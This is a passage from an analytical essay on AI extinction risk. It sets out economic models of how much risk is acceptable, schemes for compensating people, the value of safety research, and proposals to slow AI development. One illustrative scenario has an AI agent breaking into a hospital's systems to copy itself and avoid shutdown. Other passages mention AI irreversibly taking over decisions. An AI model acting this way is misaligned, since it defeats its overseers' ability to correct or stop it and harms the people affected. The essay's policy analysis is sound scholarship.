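Jones's own limits are mostly lower, because ordinary growth would make people richer even without AI. He assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and that 1% of people die each year. He discounts the future by a further 1% a year. At a risk aversion of 2, the total value of all future years is then 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the total would be 458 and the limit 29%.

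| What AI brings if it does not kill everyone | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because an extra year is worth about as much as any other year, whereas the millionth extra dollar adds almost nothing. The two more cautious planners would both reject Hubinger's figure of more than 10% if AI brought only wealth, but would accept a risk only slightly above 10% if AI doubled life expectancy.

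### Richer people have more to lose

In a simpler version of the model, Jones lets the planner use AI for as long as he likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life is at first worth six years of consumption, so the risk costs 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts using AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and he stops when it is worth ten years of consumption. At a risk aversion of 1, this takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer, and there is a one in three chance that humanity has died out. At a risk aversion of 2, he stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would cost 12% of a year's consumption, and he would never start.

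Jones points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich ones. Earlier generations would likewise accept more risk than later, richer ones. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, people in 2080 would be nearly three times as rich as people today. If risk aversion is 2, a year of their lives would be worth almost 20 years of consumption, and they would turn down the 1% annual risk that the planner accepts for people now. A generation that gambles based on its own preferences therefore takes a risk that its richer successors would probably have refused.

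A planner who cares more about the future does not always accept less risk. Suppose AI immediately brings unlimited consumption and risk aversion is 2. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because births continue at the same rate and the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being without discounting would accept a 50% risk of extinction for this longer life.

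### Why Growiec and Prettner allow so much less

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates how much risk of extinction a planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) In its scenario, AI systems take over the important decisions and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, unless the systems' goals conflict with human survival, in which case everybody dies at once. At a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of extinction of up to 0.28%. The limit falls to about 1 in 87,000 at a risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% at a risk aversion of 1.

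The gap comes from how close present life already is to the best that money could make it, not from different growth forecasts. With the same growth, discount rate and risk aversion of 1.5, Jones's way of scoring life gives a limit of about 16%. That risk aversion puts his ceiling at 8, so present life is three-quarters of the way there. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive and score life at that minimum as zero. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, which puts people 99.5% of the way to the ceiling. AI can then add almost nothing to their welfare, so any noticeable risk is too much.

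This starting point is hard to believe because it implies that, for someone who spends $40,000 a year, staying alive costs less than a dollar a year. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, whereas Jones's evidence from people's actual choices suggests $250,000. If staying alive cost $800 a year instead, the same formula would give a limit of about 9%.

Growiec and Prettner make a better argument for strictness when they suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept of extinction, because an individual who dies can leave children behind. A tunnel worker who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death expects her family to survive her. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.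 Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that his limits would be lower if they were right. This argument supports a limit below his, but it doesn't establish that the limit should be 0.28%.

The two models also count different benefits. Growiec and Prettner's planner values only consumption, so a cure for ageing would not affect the result. The planner also ignores the loss of human control that comes with even their best outcome. They argue that growth of 30% a year requires AI systems to make the high-level decisions, because slow human decision-making would hold the economy back, and they expect the handover to be irreversible. If savings cannot make up for a permanent loss of control, then the greatest wealth comes with one of the harms it is supposed to compensate for.

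### Whose preferences count

Neither model accounts for what later people would accept. Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including later people, but he discounts it and values their lives at the price Americans put on their own lives today. Growiec and Prettner use a discount rate to represent several things, including impatience and concern for equality between generations. They add that the real decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company chiefs, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. The 45% limit may therefore be closer than the 0.28% one to the preferences of the few people who will decide for everybody.

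Discounting matters most when the catastrophe is slow. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that is safe at first and wipes out humanity later. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because at a 3% discount rate a life then counts about 1/360 as much as a life today. He would also accept up to a 1.2% chance of extinction after fifty years, more than four times the chance he would accept of immediate extinction. Many of the people who would die after fifty years are not yet born. The nuclear waste committee that saw no ethical basis for discounting damage to health would have rejected this calculation.

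In Jones's main model, the catastrophe happens immediately, so it kills only people who are already alive, and everyone born later gains from AI. A living person might reasonably take the gamble the rule describes, because the chance of a better life compensates her in advance for the risk. For later people, the rule is at most a sound way to choose between two futures, like the gamble under the total view, because the wealth would go to people who had lost nothing.

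### Giving the profits away

Jones assumes everyone has the same consumption, but in practice the gains from AI go first to the people who own it. To address this, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. In their illustration, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion would give $9 billion at the 1% rate and $200 billion at the 20% rate, or about a tenth of its profit in total.

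A company loses little by signing such a promise while enormous profits are unlikely, and O'Keefe and colleagues meant it to be legally binding. But the clause binds only companies that sign, and they owe nothing under it until they make enormous profits, even if their AI causes a disaster first.

Large sums are already set aside in other forms. When OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a large stake in it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing, says the foundation held $140.2 billion of shares and the rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than Harvard or the Gates Foundation. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. The Chinese news site 金融界, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026),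 reports that it has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the American rule that private foundations distribute about 5% of their investment assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here.

The OpenAI Foundation describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That can include people born in 2060, but it gives them no claim to any particular sum. The foundation's first programmes include medical research and "AI resilience", which covers technical work to reduce AI's risks. Its money is legally committed to charitable purposes in general, because state attorneys general can sue to keep a charity's assets for those purposes.

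Anthropic's arrangements are looser. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a new wholly owned company, the Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set level. The fund might make large donations or directly pay "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the price in November's share sale. Anthropic has not said when it will start paying the money out or fully explained how it will govern the fund.

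Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge before the sale. At the sale price it was worth $112 billion, but Canelakes notes that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided on recipients or dates, and they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. Many employees who want to donate must also wait until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

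These holdings are very large for charities but far too small to compensate everyone for a global risk. The OpenAI Foundation's assets, Anthropic's fund and the founders' pledge add up to about $350 billion. If trustees spent 3% a year, as Norway does, each of the eight billion people now alive would get about $1.30 a year. At the tunnel workers' rate, a 1% risk of death would require $100,000 per person. Even if most people in the world would accept a hundredth of that, the payments would fall far short. Nearly all the compensation would therefore have to come from growth and longer lives.

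The money is also held in Anthropic shares, which are the wrong asset for compensating victims of AI. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the shares would probably collapse, and the fund would be worth least when the victims needed it most.

### A public wealth fund

A government could instead own shares in AI companies for its citizens. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in growth from AI and could pay them the returns directly. Alaska has done something similar with oil, paying residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

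Of the schemes for sharing the profits, this one would do most for people not yet born. A child born in 2060 would become a beneficiary at birth, without having been named in advance. But an American fund would pay only citizens, so a Kenyan child born the same day would bear the same risk from AI and get no dividend. A later Congress could also abolish the payments or spend the capital, as Nauru did with its savings.

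### Damages for a near miss

Courts normally make people pay for harm they have already caused, which gives a company little reason to worry about killing everyone, since no one would be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for that danger earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. They would pay punitive damages, sums beyond the victim's loss that courts usually reserve for malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either if an AI system caused a harm that a court could compensate and the accident suggested that something much worse might have happened.

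Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers to copy itself and avoid a shutdown, causing $100 million of damage. Experts testify that a model with this flaw had a 10% chance of causing such an accident and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, killing eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $80 billion. If companies whose models have this flaw end up in court only one time in ten, the court has to add $800 billion to the $100 million for them to face the full cost on average. A company that expected such a judgment would spend a great deal to remove the flaw before release.

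The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this example, that would limit them to about $900 million, roughly a thousandth of the $800 billion the calculation requires. Even without that limit, $800 billion is more than half of the $1.5 trillion at which the share sale valued Anthropic. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, the sum would be $8 trillion, which no AI company could pay. The method therefore works best for very small risks and fails at the 1% or 10% risks that worry people most. The court would also have to estimate the probability of extinction, on which experts disagree by factors of a hundred or more. No court could award damages if the first accident killed everyone.

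The money would go to the hospital, not to the billions of other people whom the flaw endangered or to anyone born later. Weil's proposal is therefore a form of mitigation, even though it involves damages. If it made companies more careful, later people would benefit without a fund, a trustee or a list of beneficiaries.

### Insurance and the SAFE AI Act

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, so that a company could not escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. This addresses part of Nozick's worry about people who take risks they cannot pay for. Because insurers would bear the loss, they would have their own reason to check how safe a model was.

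Nuclear power shows how much liability insurance can cover. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each large American reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The pool depends on the other reactors still earning money after one fails. An AI fault, by contrast, could affect every copy of a model at once, and competitors' models might share it. At $10 million a life, $16 billion would cover 1,600 deaths. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would require $1 trillion, the kind of loss that Anthropic has warned might be too large for insurers.

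The victim needs a legal claim no matter who is insured. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A patient hurt by the attack on the hospital would be a third party, since she never used the model or agreed to its terms. A person born in 2050 could be one too, if an old system harmed her and the company or its insurer still existed. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

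### Payment in each outcome

The schemes pay out in different circumstances. In the table, "success" means people keep control and no disaster happens, and a "recoverable disaster" is one after which governments, courts and markets still work.

| Scheme | Extinction | Permanent loss of control, with survivors | Recoverable disaster | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth and longer lives | Only what the victims enjoyed beforehand | Whatever the AI systems allow | Smaller gains for survivors | Large gains, probably unequal |
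| Windfall Clause | Nothing | Nothing anyone could enforce | A payment only if profits are still enormous | A share of enormous profits |
| OpenAI Foundation | Benefits of earlier grants | Grants only if people still control the assets | Grants, perhaps from shares that have fallen | Grants for causes the foundation chooses |
| Anthropic's fund and founders' pledges | Benefits of any earlier gifts | Gifts only if people still control the shares | Gifts, perhaps from shares that have collapsed | Gifts, if the company and founders follow through |
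| Public wealth fund | Dividends paid beforehand | Dividends only if the AI systems allow them | Dividends, perhaps reduced | Dividends for citizens of one country |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Nothing afterwards, though earlier cases may have lowered the risk | Nothing without independent courts | Damages for those who sue, up to what the company can pay | Damages for any near misses along the way |
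| Liability with insurance | Nothing | Nothing without independent courts | Compensation up to the limit of the cover | Compensation for ordinary accidents |

Liability with insurance matches payment to harm best, because the money goes to people who have been injured. It works for a hospital accident and perhaps for one that kills thousands, but not for losses larger than companies and insurers can pay. Profit-sharing schemes work best if AI development succeeds, when recipients have the least to be compensated for. After a permanent loss of control, whether any of these schemes pays depends on who is in charge.

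Extinction would not take away benefits that people had already enjoyed, but a child born a year before it would have had far fewer of them than an adult and would lose more of her life. Any wealth left after a catastrophe could go only to the survivors.

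## AI safety research: reducing the risk as a form of payment

Money left to future people is no use to anyone killed in an extinction. Safety research can help these people by preventing the extinction, which gives them the rest of their lives. It also protects a child born in 2060 without anyone having to identify her or maintain a fund until she is born. But a developer who makes a dangerous system less dangerous has not obviously compensated anyone for the danger that remains.

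### Cutting a risk from 10% to 4%

Suppose a developer has built an AI system with a 10% chance of killing everyone if it goes on sale. The developer funds research that lowers the chance to 4%, and then releases the system. Across a hundred such worlds, everyone would die in ten without the research and in four with it. In six worlds, the research saves the lives of eight billion people, which no fund could have done, but the victims in the four worlds where everyone still dies get nothing.

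How much the developer still owes depends on what would have happened otherwise. The table is based on the assumptions that the risks from different systems are independent and that ten more years of research would have reduced the risk to 1%.

| What would have happened otherwise | Risk in that case | Risk after the release | What remains unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the system without the research | 10% | 4% | Nothing |
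| Nobody builds such a system | 0% | 4% | 4 points |
| The developer waits ten years | 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| Only a rival releases a system, with a 10% risk | 10% | 13.6% | 3.6 points |
| The same, but the developer's release comes with research that the rival adopts | 10% | 7.8% | Nothing |

Comparing the release with a more reckless one makes the developer look better than it should. By that reasoning, anyone could earn credit by planning a disaster and then causing a smaller one.

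If nobody would otherwise have built such a system, all 4 percentage points of risk remain uncompensated. Among eight billion people, that risk amounts to 320 million expected deaths, and compensating each person at the tunnel workers' rate would take about $400,000, paid in advance. Some people alive now might value the benefits of AI that highly, but those benefits would come from the system, not the safety research.

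Compared with waiting ten years, the earlier release still leaves 3 points of added risk uncompensated. Someone who falls ill during those years might prefer the earlier release, because the system might cure her. A person born in 2060 loses little or nothing from the wait, so she can object to all 3 points.

Developers often say that somebody else will build the technology anyway. If a rival releases a system with a 10% risk, a second system with a 4% risk makes matters worse, because humanity then has to survive both (0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864). But if the rival adopts the developer's safety research and cuts its own risk to 4%, humanity is more likely to survive than if the developer had stayed out (0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.922, compared with 0.90). This excuse is therefore much stronger for a developer who gives its safety research away.

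### Mitigation, duty or compensation

Mitigation can reduce a debt without settling it. In Nozick's airport example, the airlines that paid for soundproofing still had to pay for any remaining loss in the houses' value. Similarly, safety research that cuts the risk from 10% to 4% reduces the developer's debt, but the developer still owes compensation for the 4% risk.

Developers also owe much of this work anyway, just as a car maker owes its customers brakes. If a debt cannot be paid twice, as Hedberg argued, then research that any careful developer would have done cannot also count as compensation. It is hard to say how much care a developer owes, but the minimum surely includes precautions that cost less than they are worth to the people in danger.

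Research that lowers a risk somebody else created has a better claim to count as payment. If a developer adds 4 percentage points of extinction risk and removes 4 by making rival systems safer or preventing engineered pandemics, the removal resembles the carbon offsets that Broome recommends. Broome objected to adding up gains and losses that fall on different people, but extinction kills everyone, so the people who bear the added risk also benefit from the reduction. The developer leaves each of them as safe as before, which meets Nozick's standard of full compensation.

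A living person could still complain that nobody asked her. A doctor who has lowered your risk of cancer is not entitled to then run an equal risk with your life in an experiment you know nothing about. This objection is weaker for people who are not yet born, because nobody can ask them, and an offset may be the fairest payment available to them. Offsetting works less well for smaller disasters. If AI kills a million people in one country, the developer's research does little to compensate them by preventing a pandemic in another.

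It also matters who pays. When a charity or a government funds safety research, it may save lives, but the developer hasn't compensated anybody.

### How much it is worth spending

Charles Jones had earlier modeled how much AI risk to accept in return for growth. His *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives within ten to twenty years, removing it would be worth roughly 5–10% of income a year.

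Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4% was the right amount. Another difference is that people knew staying apart would slow the virus, while nobody knows how much a dollar of AI safety research will reduce the risk.

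The model deals with this uncertainty by making assumptions about it. One person stands for the whole population and chooses what share *x* of income to spend on safety each year until the danger arrives. The danger comes once, and if humanity survives it there is no more risk. The chance of extinction is

*δ*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *φ* + *φe*<sup>−*αx*</sup>),

where *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that research could ever remove, and *α* measures how well the money works. The person spends until another dollar on safety is worth no more than a dollar of ordinary consumption.

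In Jones's main case, the risk from AI is 1% and the danger arrives in ten years. Research could remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. These results leave out the welfare of future generations.

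These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Removing all of the half percentage point of risk that can be removed would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, and on the model's assumptions it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. The draft probably compares the gain with one year of spending instead of all ten. If all ten years are counted, the same assumptions justify spending nothing on a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP a year on a 10% risk, and spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. The claim that spending 1% of GDP is justified in most cases would then fail for risks of 2% or less, but the case for very large spending would still hold for a risk as high as Hubinger's.

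Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the method American agencies use to judge road safety. They propose a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which would cost less than $400 billion, and expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and after discounting by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of that ($517 billion) goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if benefits to everyone else are ignored.

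In Jones's main case, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $11 trillion, nearly thirty times as much as Shulman and Thornley allow. They support their figure by asking readers to accept that, across a thousand possible versions of the present world, their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That claim is modest, but it covers the whole programme, which includes only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They don't estimate separately what that part would achieve.

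If the living have good reason to fund safety research for their own protection, it is harder to present that spending as a payment to later people, who benefit incidentally. In Jones's model, modest concern for a future population the size of today's raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Only the extra 13.7 points would be a sacrifice for later people's sake. The people in danger also pay for all the research themselves, so it does not compensate them. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. That would shift at least some of the cost to the people creating the risk.

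### What companies spend and promise

Reliable figures for the whole field are hard to find because companies have only begun to publish their own. Anthropic did so in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

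That was one week at one company, but it gives a sense of scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had gone into research, 6% of it would come to about $2.4 billion a year at that rate. The true figure for computing is lower because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers, though salaries would add something. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion, and ten companies each spending $2.4 billion would together spend less than a tenth of that.

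The 6% also depends on what counts as safety work. Training on human ratings, which Christiano pioneered, was meant to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn them into products people would pay for. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for limiting work that makes AI more capable. They want it to work even if companies relabel projects to get around it, so they would rather misclassify some harmless work as dangerous than miss dangerous work.

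OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. If its computing power grew as fast, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of its total three years later. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible, after both its leaders had left, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

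Others have asked for more. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), a writer using the name ptd proposes a commitment to devote 25% of compute to safety once models reach a set score on an index of AI ability. The figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison makes AI look better than it should, because nuclear engineers know much more about what their safety spending achieves.

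Recent pledges focus more on inspection than on budgets. Six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors don't lower the risk directly, but they could tell the public whether a company had kept a promise like OpenAI's.

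### Why a greater danger may weaken the will to pay

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people may spend less on safety as extinction becomes more likely, because people who might die soon have less reason to save for later. Having children normally weakens this effect, since parents can care about what their children will enjoy after they die, but extinction would kill the children too. If the population is constant and people care about their descendants as much as themselves and have no other reason for impatience, the yearly discount on the future equals the yearly risk of extinction.

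Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Humanity can then expect to last about 100 years, and research that permanently halved the risk would add another 100. If the risk is 5% a year, humanity can expect only 20 years, and halving the risk adds only 20. Because halving the risk adds less time in the more dangerous world, people there have less reason to pay for the research.

Growiec and Prettner allow that people might still support a measure they believed would work. The argument also depends on the danger lasting. In Jones's model the danger comes once, and a higher risk makes research more valuable because surviving it leads to a safe future. Defenders of safety research therefore have reason to show that the work can reduce the risk to a low level and keep it there, since merely persuading people that the danger is large could make them give up on the future.

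### When safety work fails or backfires

Nobody can yet measure how much a piece of research has lowered the risk of extinction, whereas a trustee can count the money in a fund. Suppose a developer's research is meant to cut the risk from 10% to 4%. If there is an even chance that the research did nothing, the risk is 7% on average, and the public might not learn that the research failed until the catastrophe happens.

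The evidence on whether safety training carries over to new situations is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that used fictional dilemmas. But training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores without improving the results of separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A method that works only on its own test is harmful if it persuades a developer to release the system. But research is meant to catch such failures, as Kutasov and colleagues did, and they also found other training that did carry over.

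Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, think that safety work might do harm even when it succeeds. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be cruel, because she would only fall from higher up. The corresponding argument about AI has four steps:

1. Sooner or later AI will cause a disaster, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
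2. The more powerful AI is when this first happens, the worse they expect the result to be.
3. Safety work postpones the first disaster, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make matters worse.

Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, but Cappelen and his co-authors argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that safeguards get harder to improve as they approach perfection, while destruction requires no precision.

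The second step in Cappelen and his co-authors' argument, that later failures are worse, no longer holds once AI can kill everyone. A fall from a thousand feet is no worse than a fall from five hundred. They admit this about the climber, but think AI might do worse things than kill people, such as enslaving them forever. But if extinction is the worst that can happen, each year of delay after AI becomes able to cause it gives everyone another year of life. Some safety work also makes failures happen earlier. A test can expose a fault while a model is still weak, much as a friend might notice the climber's poor grip at four feet and persuade her to come down.

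A simpler version of the objection does not assume that disaster is certain. Suppose the developer refuses to release any system with a risk above 5%. If safety research lowers a system's risk from above that limit to 4%, the developer releases it, and everyone faces a 4% risk that they would not have faced without the research. How often this happens depends on how much risk deters companies from releasing systems. Häggström's account of commercial pressure and racing suggests that it often deters them very little, in which case the research does more good than harm.

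Safety spending can also be used to justify taking more risk. A company that has cut its risk to 4% may then train a more powerful system that brings the risk back up to 10%, and point to its larger safety budget when criticised. McKinnon proposed forbidding some emissions however much a rich polluter was willing to pay. Governments could likewise cap the total risk a company may create, however much it spends on research, if they could find a way to measure that risk.

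### Slowing down instead

Companies and governments could also protect future people by giving researchers more time. In July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. In November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve itself, and pace the development of the most advanced models.

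Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first and partly because he thinks people can build it safely. The table above partly supports his worry about rivals. If a developer waits while a rival releases a system with a 10% risk, the total risk stays at 10% instead of rising to 13.6%. The developer can reduce the rival's 10% only by using the time to produce research that the rival adopts. His argument is weaker against a pause that the rivals also observe.

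Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company gives something up by delaying, but later people don't have to collect it, as they would a payment into a fund.

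*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. It compares taking computing power for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities work, which slows the company. In a scenario where going ahead at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. Slowing capabilities work as well improves the result by less than one point.

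Slowing down helps so little in this model because it gives researchers more time before each new AI model arrives but also exposes people to each one for longer. Gan allows no delay longer than twelve months, so the result is weak evidence about waiting ten years or not building the system at all. A 51% chance of catastrophe also leaves far more risk uncompensated than the 4% in the developer's case.

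Under Gan's scheme, as under the American waste fund, the people who enjoy a technology pay for protection against it. Governments could go further and pay AI researchers large salaries to do something else. Shulman and Thornley say voters would reject this policy if its only purpose were to bring about future generations. But people alive today would have their own reasons to pay for a slowdown if they believed their chance of dying was close to 10%.

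The burden of a delay falls on people alive now, including patients waiting for a cure, and on companies that are afraid of losing their lead. That fear may explain why Anthropic chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommended. A waiting period that bound every company would remove much of the fear, but only in countries that agreed to enforce it.
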